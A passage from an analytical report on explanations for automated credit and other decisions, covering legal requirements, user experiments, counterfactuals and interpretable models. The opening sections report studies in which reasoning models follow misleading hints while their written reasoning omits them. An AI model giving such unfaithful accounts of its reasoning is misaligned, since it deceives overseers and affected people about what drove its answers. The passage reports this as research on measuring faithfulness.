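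In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used this design on 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before giving a final answer. Young gave them 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used another language model to classify whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

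It did so in 69.7% of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint made a big difference:

| Hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% |
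| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The hints that resemble ordinary workplace pressure were the least likely to appear in the reasoning. This is worrying for lending and recruitment, where a file may well contain an earlier decision or a senior colleague's opinion.

These rates are much higher than the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 found in an influential 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. Young tested DeepSeek-R1 again and got 74.8%, probably in part because the new hints were more explicit and the judge counted more replies as acknowledgements. The hosted model may also have changed. The higher rates therefore don't show that models have become that much more faithful.

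Even within Young's study, the measured faithfulness rate depends on how replies are judged. A second procedure, which searched for key phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% under the first. For hints about the professor's opinion, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. A reply can mention the professor without attributing the answer to the professor's opinion, and the two procedures treated such replies differently. Anyone who quotes a single faithfulness rate for a language model should also say how it was measured.

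Affected people may never see a model's reasoning text, so the final answer matters more to them. Young searched both for words connected with the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. These are rough word counts, which a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), distinguishes from a measure of overall faithfulness. Still, a bank that sends customers only the final answer could leave out an influence that appears in its own records, so an auditor should ask for the reasoning text as well.

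Researchers have also tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. In an earlier study that Young describes, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need that reasoning to reach it. The results varied a good deal from task to task.

Another approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives a predictor the model's explanation and asks it to guess the model's answer to a slightly different case. Its main finding is that the explanations do help. Whether an explanation helps prediction is a more practical standard than whether it discloses every influence, and closer to what an applicant needs when deciding what to change.

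Explanations that usually help can still be badly misleading in a particular case. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 and gave their occupation as the main reason, without mentioning race or marital status. The prediction reversed when the researchers kept the occupation the same but changed the person from white to Black and from never married to divorced. Because they changed both details at once, the example doesn't show which one was responsible. A lender or employer could find out by changing them one at a time, and should do so before sending anyone a letter that mentions only their job.

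## Do people understand and use the explanations they get?

Suppose the bank's refusal letter correctly gives a missed payment as the main reason for its decision, but someone else missed that payment. The applicant may find the letter clear, feel well informed, and work out that she would have got the loan with a clean record. None of this helps her much unless she notices the error, and even then she has to persuade the bank to correct her file and reconsider.

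Researchers have tested few explanation methods on people. State and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which only about a fifth of the methods had been through a user study. Existing studies often measure different outcomes under the same name.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | How a study can measure it | Where the law aims at it |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling informed | Ask people whether the explanation satisfies them | Nowhere, as an end in itself |
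| Predicting what the system will do | Ask how a change in the inputs would affect the result | US credit notices, so that applicants can improve their chances; AI Act Articles 13 and 14, so that users can interpret outputs |
| Spotting an error | Plant a mistake and see who catches it | US credit notices; GDPR access to personal data; human oversight under the AI Act; the US exemption for medical software that doctors can check |
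| Contesting or changing a result | Count the decisions that people get reversed | GDPR Article 22(3); EU Consumer Credit Directive; less directly, AI Act Article 86, which can support a complaint |

According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the Fair Credit Reporting Act notice alerts consumers to negative information and gives them 60 days to ask for details, so that they can correct any errors. ECOA notices are also meant to deter discrimination and help applicants qualify next time.

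People can also change a result in two different ways. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) contrasts a borrower who accepts that she was a bad risk and improves her finances with one who says the lender misjudged her and she would have repaid. The first borrower can use the statement "we would have approved you with debts of €10,000" to make a plan, but it helps the second very little unless the bank has her debts wrong. Evidence that the prediction is unreliable would help the second borrower more, for instance that other equally well-supported models predict she would repay, but ordinary refusal letters don't include it.

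An outcome is even harder to contest when a person made the final decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that the applicant then also needs to understand how that person used the model's recommendation.

### What legal experts found missing

State and colleagues approached about thirty experts on the GDPR and automated decisions. Nine returned valid questionnaires, and six gave interviews of about half an hour. Most were academics. They acted as a bank's in-house legal adviser and reviewed explanations meant for customers whose loan applications had been automatically refused. Of the two refusals, one was correct and the other occurred because the model had wrongly labelled the customer high-risk.

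Every expert saw a global SHAP chart of the model's most important inputs and two of three local explanations. The three were a SHAP chart for the individual customer, a table of two counterfactuals from the DiCE method, and two if-then rules from the LORE method. One rule gave the reasons for the refusal, and the other gave a change that would reverse it.

| Explanation | Experts who assessed it | Would it let the customer contest the decision? | Would it let the customer check that the decision was lawful and fair? |
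|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP chart | 9 | No | No |
| Local SHAP chart | 8 | Evenly divided | Mostly no |
| Counterfactuals | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | Mostly no |
| If-then rules | 4 | No or unsure | Divided |

The experts complained that the global chart contained nothing about the customer. The local explanations were more relevant but still hard to follow, even for lawyers who had read about the subject. The rules did not make clear how other changes in the customer's circumstances would affect the result. The rules also used rescaled numbers. One condition, for example, was a loan amount of 0.06 or less, which no customer could convert to euros.

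The counterfactuals were easier to read but could be odd. According to one, the customer would have got the loan if they had an overdrawn current account instead of no current account, and at least three dependants instead of two or fewer. Nobody could sensibly act on this, but it might prompt a regulator to ask what the model had learned.

The main thing missing for checking lawfulness was a legal justification for the decision. Two interviewees argued strongly for adding one, and Górski also recommends it. One questionnaire respondent thought the counterfactuals might make a customer happy but found it hard to imagine how an individual could use them to assess discrimination.

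To help the customer, the experts generally wanted plain-language text alongside any chart, and several favoured explaining both the model in general and the individual case. One suggested giving a short explanation first, with more detail for anyone who clicks. The experts wanted customers to get the same information whether the refusal was correct or mistaken, which makes sense because a customer doesn't know which it was.

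State and colleagues' study had only nine participants, too few to establish what GDPR lawyers think in general. The researchers acknowledge that they asked some leading questions and told participants to assume the bank was honest. The study also predates the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, in which the Court of Justice suggested that companies could explain how different data would have changed the result. The experts' slight preference for counterfactuals as a basis for contesting decisions is still consistent with that suggestion.

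### More detail, more confidence, worse judgment

The best evidence on lay people comes from a randomised experiment published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications and asked them to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each. They paid participants for correct answers and warned them that the algorithm could make mistakes.

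Two decisions were correct. The other three were refusals with different faults:

- The algorithm used wrong data, recording a debt collection account when the applicant's profile showed none.
- It relied entirely on debt collection accounts and ignored the applicant's £180,000 income and low use of credit.
- It failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant got one of four explanations. The baseline listed all the data available to the algorithm, the data's sources and the averages for past applicants, without showing how the algorithm used the data. The second listed only the factors the algorithm used, with the importance and direction of each factor's effect, like a feature attribution. The third added sources and averages to that list, and the fourth also included the exact decision rule.

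| | All available data (baseline) | Factors used | Factors, sources and averages | The same plus the decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments overall | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Caught the wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Caught the reliance on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Caught the failure to consider relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important factor | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
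| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

*The last three columns show differences from the baseline in percentage points.*

People who saw the decision rule were more confident and better at identifying the most important factor than people who saw only the data, but they were much worse at noticing that the algorithm had relied on too little. The baseline explanation produced the most accurate judgments overall, yet it would have ranked last in a study that measured only confidence or only whether people could name the most important factor.

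Belton and colleagues suspect that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether it was a good rule. General suspicion among people who saw only the data would explain the result less well, because 94% of them accepted the correct refusal, about the same as in the other groups. But this evidence is limited, because there was only one correct refusal to judge.

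The overall ranking depends on the mix of errors. Two of the three faults were in the algorithm's logic, and explanations of that logic did badly at revealing them. A lender whose usual mistake is a wrong record might do slightly better by listing the factors it used. A real bank also might not consider the two refusals caused by faulty logic wrong, since the researchers defined errors by their own simplified predictions of who would miss a payment. Everyone in the experiment got some explanation, so it can't show whether any of them is better than none.

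These refusals were hypothetical, and the applicant's true details were on the same screen. A real applicant has to remember her details or look them up, and she may be upset about the decision. There seems to be no published controlled test of the refusal notices lenders actually send. British lenders have a reason to run one, because the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications help customers make properly informed decisions.

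### Which explanations do people prefer?

Preference studies are easier to run than studies of understanding or use. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested "even if" explanations, such as "even if you had asked for a smaller loan, we would have refused you". Participants read 32 loan scenarios and compared a basic explanation with one that also mentioned a second factor supporting the result. They found the fuller explanation more useful in 80% of comparisons for refusals and 69% for approvals.

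*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) also had lay people rate counterfactuals on scales that included satisfaction. Lenders can use such ratings to avoid sending letters people dislike. But in the FCA experiment, 62% of the baseline group thought they had enough information, and the share was 12 to 16 points higher in the groups that judged the decisions less accurately.

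### When do explanations help?

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to act as lenders and decide eight loan requests each. The study compared decisions made without AI, with AI advice alone, and with advice plus one of four kinds of explanation: feature attributions, counterfactuals, rules or similar past cases.

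Feature attributions did not improve people's accuracy more than the other kinds of AI assistance did. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand, but counterfactuals improved overall accuracy. When the AI was right, counterfactuals led people to rely on it more and reduced their mental effort. An organisation that chooses explanations by asking staff which they understand best could therefore reject the most useful kind.

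The gain came largely from people following good advice, so it may disappear when the advice is bad. Cau and Spano describe a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people predicted incomes with an AI's help. Showing similar examples improved accuracy when the AI was right, while showing feature attributions tended to make people rely on it too much when it was wrong. Clinicians have the same difficulty with faulty medical models. Showing a high confidence figure can make the problem worse. In Cau and Spano's own experiment, it significantly increased people's reliance on the AI.

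Explanations seem more useful when people can compare them with what they already know. In every group of the FCA experiment, over 90% of participants caught the wrong data, because they could compare the algorithm's record with the applicant's profile. They had no similar way to judge how much weight a debt collection account deserved.

It may also help to design explanations around the judgment a person has to make. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus explanations based on definitions of fairness. These explanations addressed the question the researchers wanted people to consider, and the paper reports that they made people's decisions fairer. The study was small and online, and a parole board would have far more information and responsibility.

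### How often do people ask for explanations and win?

No published figures seem to exist on how often refused borrowers request an explanation, how many then contest the decision, or how many succeed. Any one of these numbers would be easy to misread without the others.

Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 500 people in a year. Among everyone it refuses, 200 people ask for an explanation, 40 contest the decision, and ten who were wrongly refused get it reversed. The lender could truthfully report that a quarter of challenges succeed, although 490 wrong refusals still stand. Lenders could count requests, challenges and reversals from their own records, but to estimate how many unchallenged refusals were wrong, they would need to re-examine a random sample of them.

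Legal cases offer some evidence about the few disputes that reach court. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Stewart counted a case as successful if it led to a judgment, injunction or formal finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence about the system | Successful | Unsuccessful | Success rate |
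|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Six of the eight failures with access were cases against online platforms, which US law shielded from liability whatever the evidence showed.

Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and does not treat it as proof that access causes success. The classification is also a problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised people over 50, but claimants who can do that probably have stronger cases anyway. Stewart was also the only person who classified the cases.

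Two of the cases show how evidence can help in challenging an AI system. The US agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup after finding that the company's hiring system showed a pattern of rejecting older applicants. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, the defendant could not verify his COMPAS risk-assessment score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use.

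Stewart proposes letting affected people test a system with altered inputs before they go to court. The applicant whose file wrongly lists a missed payment could run it again without that entry and show the bank that she would have been approved. She would not need access to the model's internal workings. She would still need someone at the bank with the authority to change the decision, which the EU's credit rules are meant to provide but American credit law does not.

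### What banks and their supervisors ask for

Banks have mostly thought about explanations for their own staff and supervisors. For *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues held 13 interviews at three Dutch banks and two supervisory authorities. They asked which of ten types of information supervisors need about AI used in consumer credit, credit risk and money laundering detection.

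The supervisors wanted all ten in every case, including the training data, the reasons for particular outcomes and the names of the people accountable. The banks disagreed. For consumer credit, one bank chose all ten, while another chose six and left out the system's accuracy and the reasons for particular outcomes. Kuiper and colleagues conclude that supervisors wanted an explanation of the whole system and how it is managed, whereas banks tended to think of explaining the model. They add that the bankers may simply have known less about the law.

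One bank considered its developers the most important audience for explanations of its consumer credit model. It thought it could also explain the model to customers, but would first have to learn what different groups would understand. Another bank withheld details of its mortgage model from the employees who used it, so that they could not game it.

These earlier interviews took place before the AI Act existed, and the banks' credit models were mostly simple. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people, including executives, developers and regulators, between April and November 2025. The interviewees treated accuracy and legal compliance as non-negotiable, and speed and cost as practical limits. How easy a system was to understand affected whether staff trusted and used it at all.

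A bank that chooses explanations for this reason may find that people use them willingly but don't make better decisions, as the FCA experiment suggests. The bank could check by giving loan officers a mix of correct and deliberately faulty recommendations and recording which ones they overrule. It would need a separate test to find out what helps customers, and neither interview study included borrowers.

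## Where do the demands for understandable and faithful explanations conflict?

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a provider's instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", but nobody can describe a complicated model both concisely and completely. Most of the other laws avoid this difficulty by not requiring completeness. Regulation B requires the principal reasons, and the GDPR, as the Court of Justice reads it, requires a concise account of the procedure "actually applied". A short letter can satisfy either law as long as everything in it is true.

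Different laws also require explanations to have different properties. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (Fresz et al., 2024) derives requirements from the GDPR, from product safety and liability law, and from the duty of company managers to check that advice is plausible before they rely on it. Completeness trades off against compactness. The paper concludes that current methods fall short, especially on correctness, its term for faithfulness.

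An organisation can often deal with these differences by writing separate documents for different readers. The conflict is real when one reader needs an explanation that is both understandable and faithful but cannot have both, or when no document contains the information a reader needs.

### A refusal with a combined penalty

Suppose the software company updates the model behind the €10,000 refusal. The new version adds a penalty for people who work part time and owe more than €12,000. Income and debt are again in thousands of euros.

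score = −1.6 − 0.05 × income + 0.08 × debt + 0.6 × missed payments + 0.6 (only if part time and debt above 12)

The applicant works part time, so her score is −1.6 − 1.5 + 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 = −0.7, which still means a 33% risk of default. The bank approves anyone below 25%, and it now sends people between 25% and 40% to a loan officer. He refused her. Any one of these changes would have got her approved automatically:

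| Change | Her risk of default |
|---|---|
| Debts of €12,000 | 18% |
| No missed payment | 21% |
| Full-time work at the same income | 21% |
| Income of €38,000 | Just under 25% |

### A short account leaves things out

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model in every case, a bank could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether it is wrong in her case.

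The two demands can conflict when an explanation stands in for the whole model. But "you would have been approved with debts of €12,000" is a claim about one applicant, which the bank can check by running the model once. Shortening an explanation by generalising can make it false. "We refuse people who owe more than €12,000" is just as easy to read, but it is false because a full-time worker with an otherwise identical file would have got the loan.

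The pressure to be brief comes mainly from Article 12(1) of the GDPR. Brevity harms applicants whose problem lies in something the bank left out of the letter explaining its decision. If a model has 300 inputs and the letter names the four that counted most, an error in the fifth could have changed the decision without appearing in the letter. The applicant can, however, use the GDPR to get a copy of her data and look for the error there, so this conflict is mostly only apparent.

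### A list of reasons hides how they combine

Regulation B lets a lender list only "existing debt, part-time work, missed payment" as its reasons. All three are true, but they look like separate problems, so the applicant cannot tell that part-time work would stop counting against her once her debts fell to €12,000. She may try to fix the wrong thing, as with the two lenders who gave identical reasons even though their applicants needed opposite advice.

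An auditor's report would show how debt and part-time work combined in the decision, but the applicant will never see that report. The letter would help her more if it added, "Your debt counted more heavily because you work part time." She could easily follow that sentence, so the two demands don't really conflict for this model. American law allows the letter to omit the sentence but doesn't require the omission. In Europe, the Consumer Credit Directive requires an explanation of the "logic", which is a good argument for including it.

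Understandable and faithful explanations conflict when many combinations of inputs affect a model's output. With 20 inputs, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. If dozens of these affected a person's score, a letter describing them all would be unreadable, but leaving them out could omit what decided the case. Giving someone else a fuller document would not solve this, because the person affected has to decide what to change. That person would need either a simpler model or a way to try out changes before making them.

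### A true counterfactual can hide the reason

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) made the original case for using counterfactuals under the GDPR. In Bordt and colleagues' summary, the paper argued that explanations should help people understand, contest and alter decisions, and that counterfactuals could do this. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result, which also encourages this approach.

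If the letter says only that debts of €12,000 would have been low enough for approval, it is true, clear and useful to someone who wants to reapply. But it doesn't tell the applicant that a full-time worker with the same income, debts and payment record would have been approved. If most part-time workers are women, that fact could lead to a discrimination complaint.

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, describe how this kind of omission happens. An explanation that contrasts two outcomes identifies causes only among the facts that differ between them. The applicant works part time in both her real application and the imagined one with less debt, so the explanation omits her part-time work. Fresz and colleagues also find that counterfactuals alone are not enough.

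This harms an applicant who wants to contest the decision rather than comply with it. A regulator's file could reveal the pattern, but she would have to rely on a regulator to look. The letter could be both clear and true, since "you would have been approved if you worked full time" is as short and plain as the sentence about debt. The conflict is between her interests and the lender's. For a model this small, a rule could require the letter to name every input that would have reversed the decision if it alone had been different, which in this case means four inputs.

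### The software's reasons may not be the decision's reasons

When a loan officer makes the final decision, Article 86 of the AI Act, the Consumer Credit Directive and Regulation B can all require more than a faithful account of the model.

Suppose the loan officer refused the applicant because he noticed that her job contract ends in five months, which is not among the model's inputs. A letter about her debt would accurately explain the model's output but not why she was refused. She might already have a renewed contract and not know that it matters. Or suppose he only looked at the 33% and agreed with it. A letter saying that he weighed her circumstances would then be easy to understand but untrue.

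A second document cannot solve this problem unless the officer wrote down his reasons at the time. Even then, he may be mistaken about why he made the decision. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons they give for it. A judge's intuition or bias may influence a ruling without appearing in the published reasons, and the same could be true of a loan officer's decision.

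This conflict is the hardest of the four to resolve. The bank can't rerun the officer's decision with one input changed, as it can with a model. It can ask him to record his view before he sees the score, or count how often officers depart from it, but neither would prove why he refused this applicant.

### One refusal in four documents

The AI Act's three layers of explanation, as *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) describes them, are technical documentation, instructions for the deployer and explanations for affected people. The bank in the example has also hired an auditor, and a regulator has opened an investigation. The applicant's letter reads:

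> We used your income, your debts of €15,000, your payment record and your working hours. We did not use your sex. We refused mainly because of your debt. We would have approved you with debts of €12,000. A loan officer made the final decision.

The other three readers get much more:

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Developer's file | The formula, the training data, the test results, and the reason for adding the penalty: part-time workers with large debts had defaulted more often |
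| Auditor's report | A rerun of 500 counterfactuals from past letters, of which 488 held up; a count showing that loan officers approved six of the last 1,000 people referred to them |
| Regulator's file | Approval rates of 70% for men and 58% for women, the bank's evidence that the penalty predicts defaults, and copies of the letters |

With these documents, someone can test each statement in the letter, but that person is seldom the applicant.

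| Statement in the letter | Evidence that tests it | Who can use that evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her debts are €15,000 | Her own statements | The applicant | True |
| The bank did not use her sex | The formula | Developer, auditor, regulator | True, though women are approved less often |
| Debt was the main reason | The formula and the bank's choice of comparison | Developer, auditor, regulator | Depends on the comparison |
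| Debts of €12,000 would have been low enough | A rerun of the model | Developer, auditor, regulator; the applicant only by paying off €3,000 and reapplying | True |
| A loan officer made the final decision | Records of referrals and of what he looked at | Auditor, regulator | Doubtful |

Debt is the main reason only because of the comparison the bank chose. The bank used a full-time worker who earns €36,000, owes €10,000 and has never missed a payment. With that comparison, SHAP attributes 0.7 of the 1.9-point gap to debt, more than to any other input. If the worker owed €13,000 instead, debt would get the smallest share, 0.16. Naming the comparison would add only one sentence to the letter.

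The statement about the loan officer has the biggest legal consequences. If officers approve only six referrals in 1,000, they may be following whatever the software recommends, and Article 22 of the GDPR may apply after all. The figure doesn't show that this happened in her case, since this officer may have read her file carefully. If his only note is "agree with score", none of the four documents will show what he thought.

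### Layered explanations, tested against the model

One proposal is to give each reader a suitable layer of explanation and test the simplest layer against the model. Before sending the letter, the bank's software could rerun the application with debts of €12,000 and block the letter if the model still rejected it. This check would have caught the 12 false counterfactuals the auditor found. It also answers part of Rudin's objection, because the bank would test every letter instead of relying on an explanation that is right 90% of the time.

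Researchers have also developed ways to test a whole explanation method. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations into a predictor and measures how closely that predictor matches the black box. At the correlations typical of tabular data, the mismatch from correlated inputs lowered R², a measure of how much of the variation a predictor captures, by 1% to 2%. During development, the researchers found that reading the wrong part of LIME's output reversed every explanation. They now check for this error by running LIME on a model whose correct answer they know. Without such a test, a lender that made the same mistake could tell people that factors in their favor had counted against them.

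However, an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that included race to predict COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. In the loan example, a stand-in model could predict many refusals from the applicant's sex, although the bank's model does not use sex as an input.

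A test can also miss the same things the explanation misses. The predictor in the 2026 study adds up one curve for each input, so it could not represent a penalty that depends on debt and part-time work together. A bank could pass that test with an explanation that omits the combination the applicant most needs to know about. The proposal works well for specific claims, such as a counterfactual, but much less well for a general claim that an explanation is faithful.

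### Interpretable models for important decisions

Rudin would avoid the problem by using models that people can read. For example, a lender could refuse anyone who meets any condition on a list, such as having both a recent late payment and a high share of late accounts. The list might contain hundreds of conditions, but the refusal letter would need to quote only the one that applied. That condition would be understandable, faithful and enough to explain the refusal.

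Simpler models also give staff fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff enter 1% of all factors wrongly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes uses whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule, also suggested by Rudin, would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin expects good interpretable models to be common because limited data usually allow many different models to perform almost equally well, and some of these are likely to be simple. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box and explain it, but interpretable models predicted just as well.

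More recent evidence is mixed. Researchers usually measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who defaulted as riskier than a random person who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) tested an additive model, which fits a curve for each input and adds up the results. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods, including new models already trained on many other tables. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) made a similar comparison for heart disease.

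| Study | Data | Interpretable model | Best complex model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | Loans from the American platform Lending Club | 0.674 (additive), 0.665 (logistic regression) | 0.669 |
| Baesens and colleagues | Six loan datasets with 15% defaults | 0.716 (logistic regression) | 0.783 |
| *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* | Tabular data | 0.900 (additive) | 0.917 |
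| *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* | Health survey | 0.843 (additive) | 0.844 |

The result from Baesens and colleagues is the strongest evidence against Rudin. Given 100 pairs, each with one defaulter and one good borrower, logistic regression would rank about 72 correctly and the best new model about 78. A bank that gave up this much accuracy to make its letters clearer would refuse more people who would have repaid.

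But Baesens and colleagues did not test an additive model of the kind that did well elsewhere, and their logistic regression lacked the carefully grouped inputs that lenders use in scorecards. Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their complex model much and used data from a single platform. Neither study compared the best new models with the best additive ones on the same loans.

The most accurate model in the Baesens study predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average, whereas logistic regression was almost exactly right overall. This error matters less for ranking applicants than for deciding how much money a bank should hold against losses, and the bank could correct it.

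Logistic regression remains the standard in regulated consumer lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Rudin's stronger rule might therefore change less than it appears to, at least for traditional lenders. The rule would still need to define "equally well". In the main test by Baesens and colleagues, the best new model scored 0.764 and the best older one 0.750, and a regulator would have to decide whether that gap justifies using a model nobody can interpret.

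People can't always read a model that is labeled "interpretable." Koike (2026), in *BAM*, observes that additive models with paired inputs often produce such irregular shapes that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Schwartz and colleagues found one pair that made people with small loans and high incomes look riskier than people with large loans and low incomes. A search for simpler versions showed that removing all the pairs barely reduced performance, and that ten of the 86 inputs did nearly as well as the full set.

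Companies may also resist interpretable models because they make money from secrecy, which Rudin considers a major obstacle. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) suggests that a lender could use an interpretable model without publishing it. Applicants would get faithful explanations of their own cases, but somebody with access to the model would again have to confirm them. Whichever model the lender chose, it would not reveal the loan officer's own reasoning.

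### Legal justification

Górski would add a legal justification to the technical explanation. The best argument for this is a comparison with courts. People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, because they can challenge each of these. They don't expect a record of the judge's brain activity. Polish judges may consult an expert and rarely disagree with one in practice, but they cannot justify a ruling just by saying that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should face a similar expectation.

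A justification would explain to the applicant why the bank considers part-time work relevant to repayment and why it may give this more weight for people with large debts. She could reply that her hours have been stable for nine years. Prajescu and Confalonieri show how software might organise such an exchange. It could set out one rule favouring each side and a third that determines which prevails, so she would know which step to challenge. Bordt and colleagues report broad agreement that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable.

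However, a justification can be as unfaithful as the "employment stability" letter. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case data and the output of technical explanation methods. Górski acknowledges that the models can invent facts and proposes supporting them with logical rules written by experts. Such rules could stop a letter from citing a debt that doesn't exist, but they could not show that a real debt caused the refusal. As the drafting improves, readers will find it harder to notice when a justification is unrelated to the decision.

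The comparison with courts also leaves out appeals. A judge's published reasons matter partly because a higher court can examine them and change the result if they are bad. A bank's justification would need a similar review to have the same value. The Consumer Credit Directive provides for a review, but the bank conducts it.

### Checking by authorities

In a 2017 article, Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation was unlikely to fully remedy the harm algorithms cause, and feared that it could create a "transparency fallacy". They saw more promise in other parts of the GDPR, such as impact assessments and certification, which make organisations deal with risks before anyone has to complain. A broader version of this idea would leave most of the checking to authorities.

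The four documents support the argument because the applicant can confirm one statement for free, while a regulator can test nearly all the statements and see the gap between men and women. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a real example of a pattern that individuals could hardly have found, even with a perfectly clear letter about their own case. According to Prajescu and Confalonieri, the tax authority's algorithm was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality as possible fraudsters.

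But a public authority ran that system, and officials relied on its results because, in Górski's phrase, the "computer said so". Authorities also have limited staff and choose their own priorities. In Vienna, for example, the final ruling in CK's case went unenforced. Without explanations of their own, people would have little evidence to prompt an investigation or to criticise an authority that did nothing. BEUC's plan for an explanation followed by a complaint would keep both routes open.

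An authority also lacks some facts that only the affected person has. It could rerun the model on the applicant's file, confirm the 33%, verify every counterfactual and find the letter faithful, without knowing that the missed payment on her file belongs to somebody else. The applicant would notice the error, but only if the bank told her that the missed payment counted.
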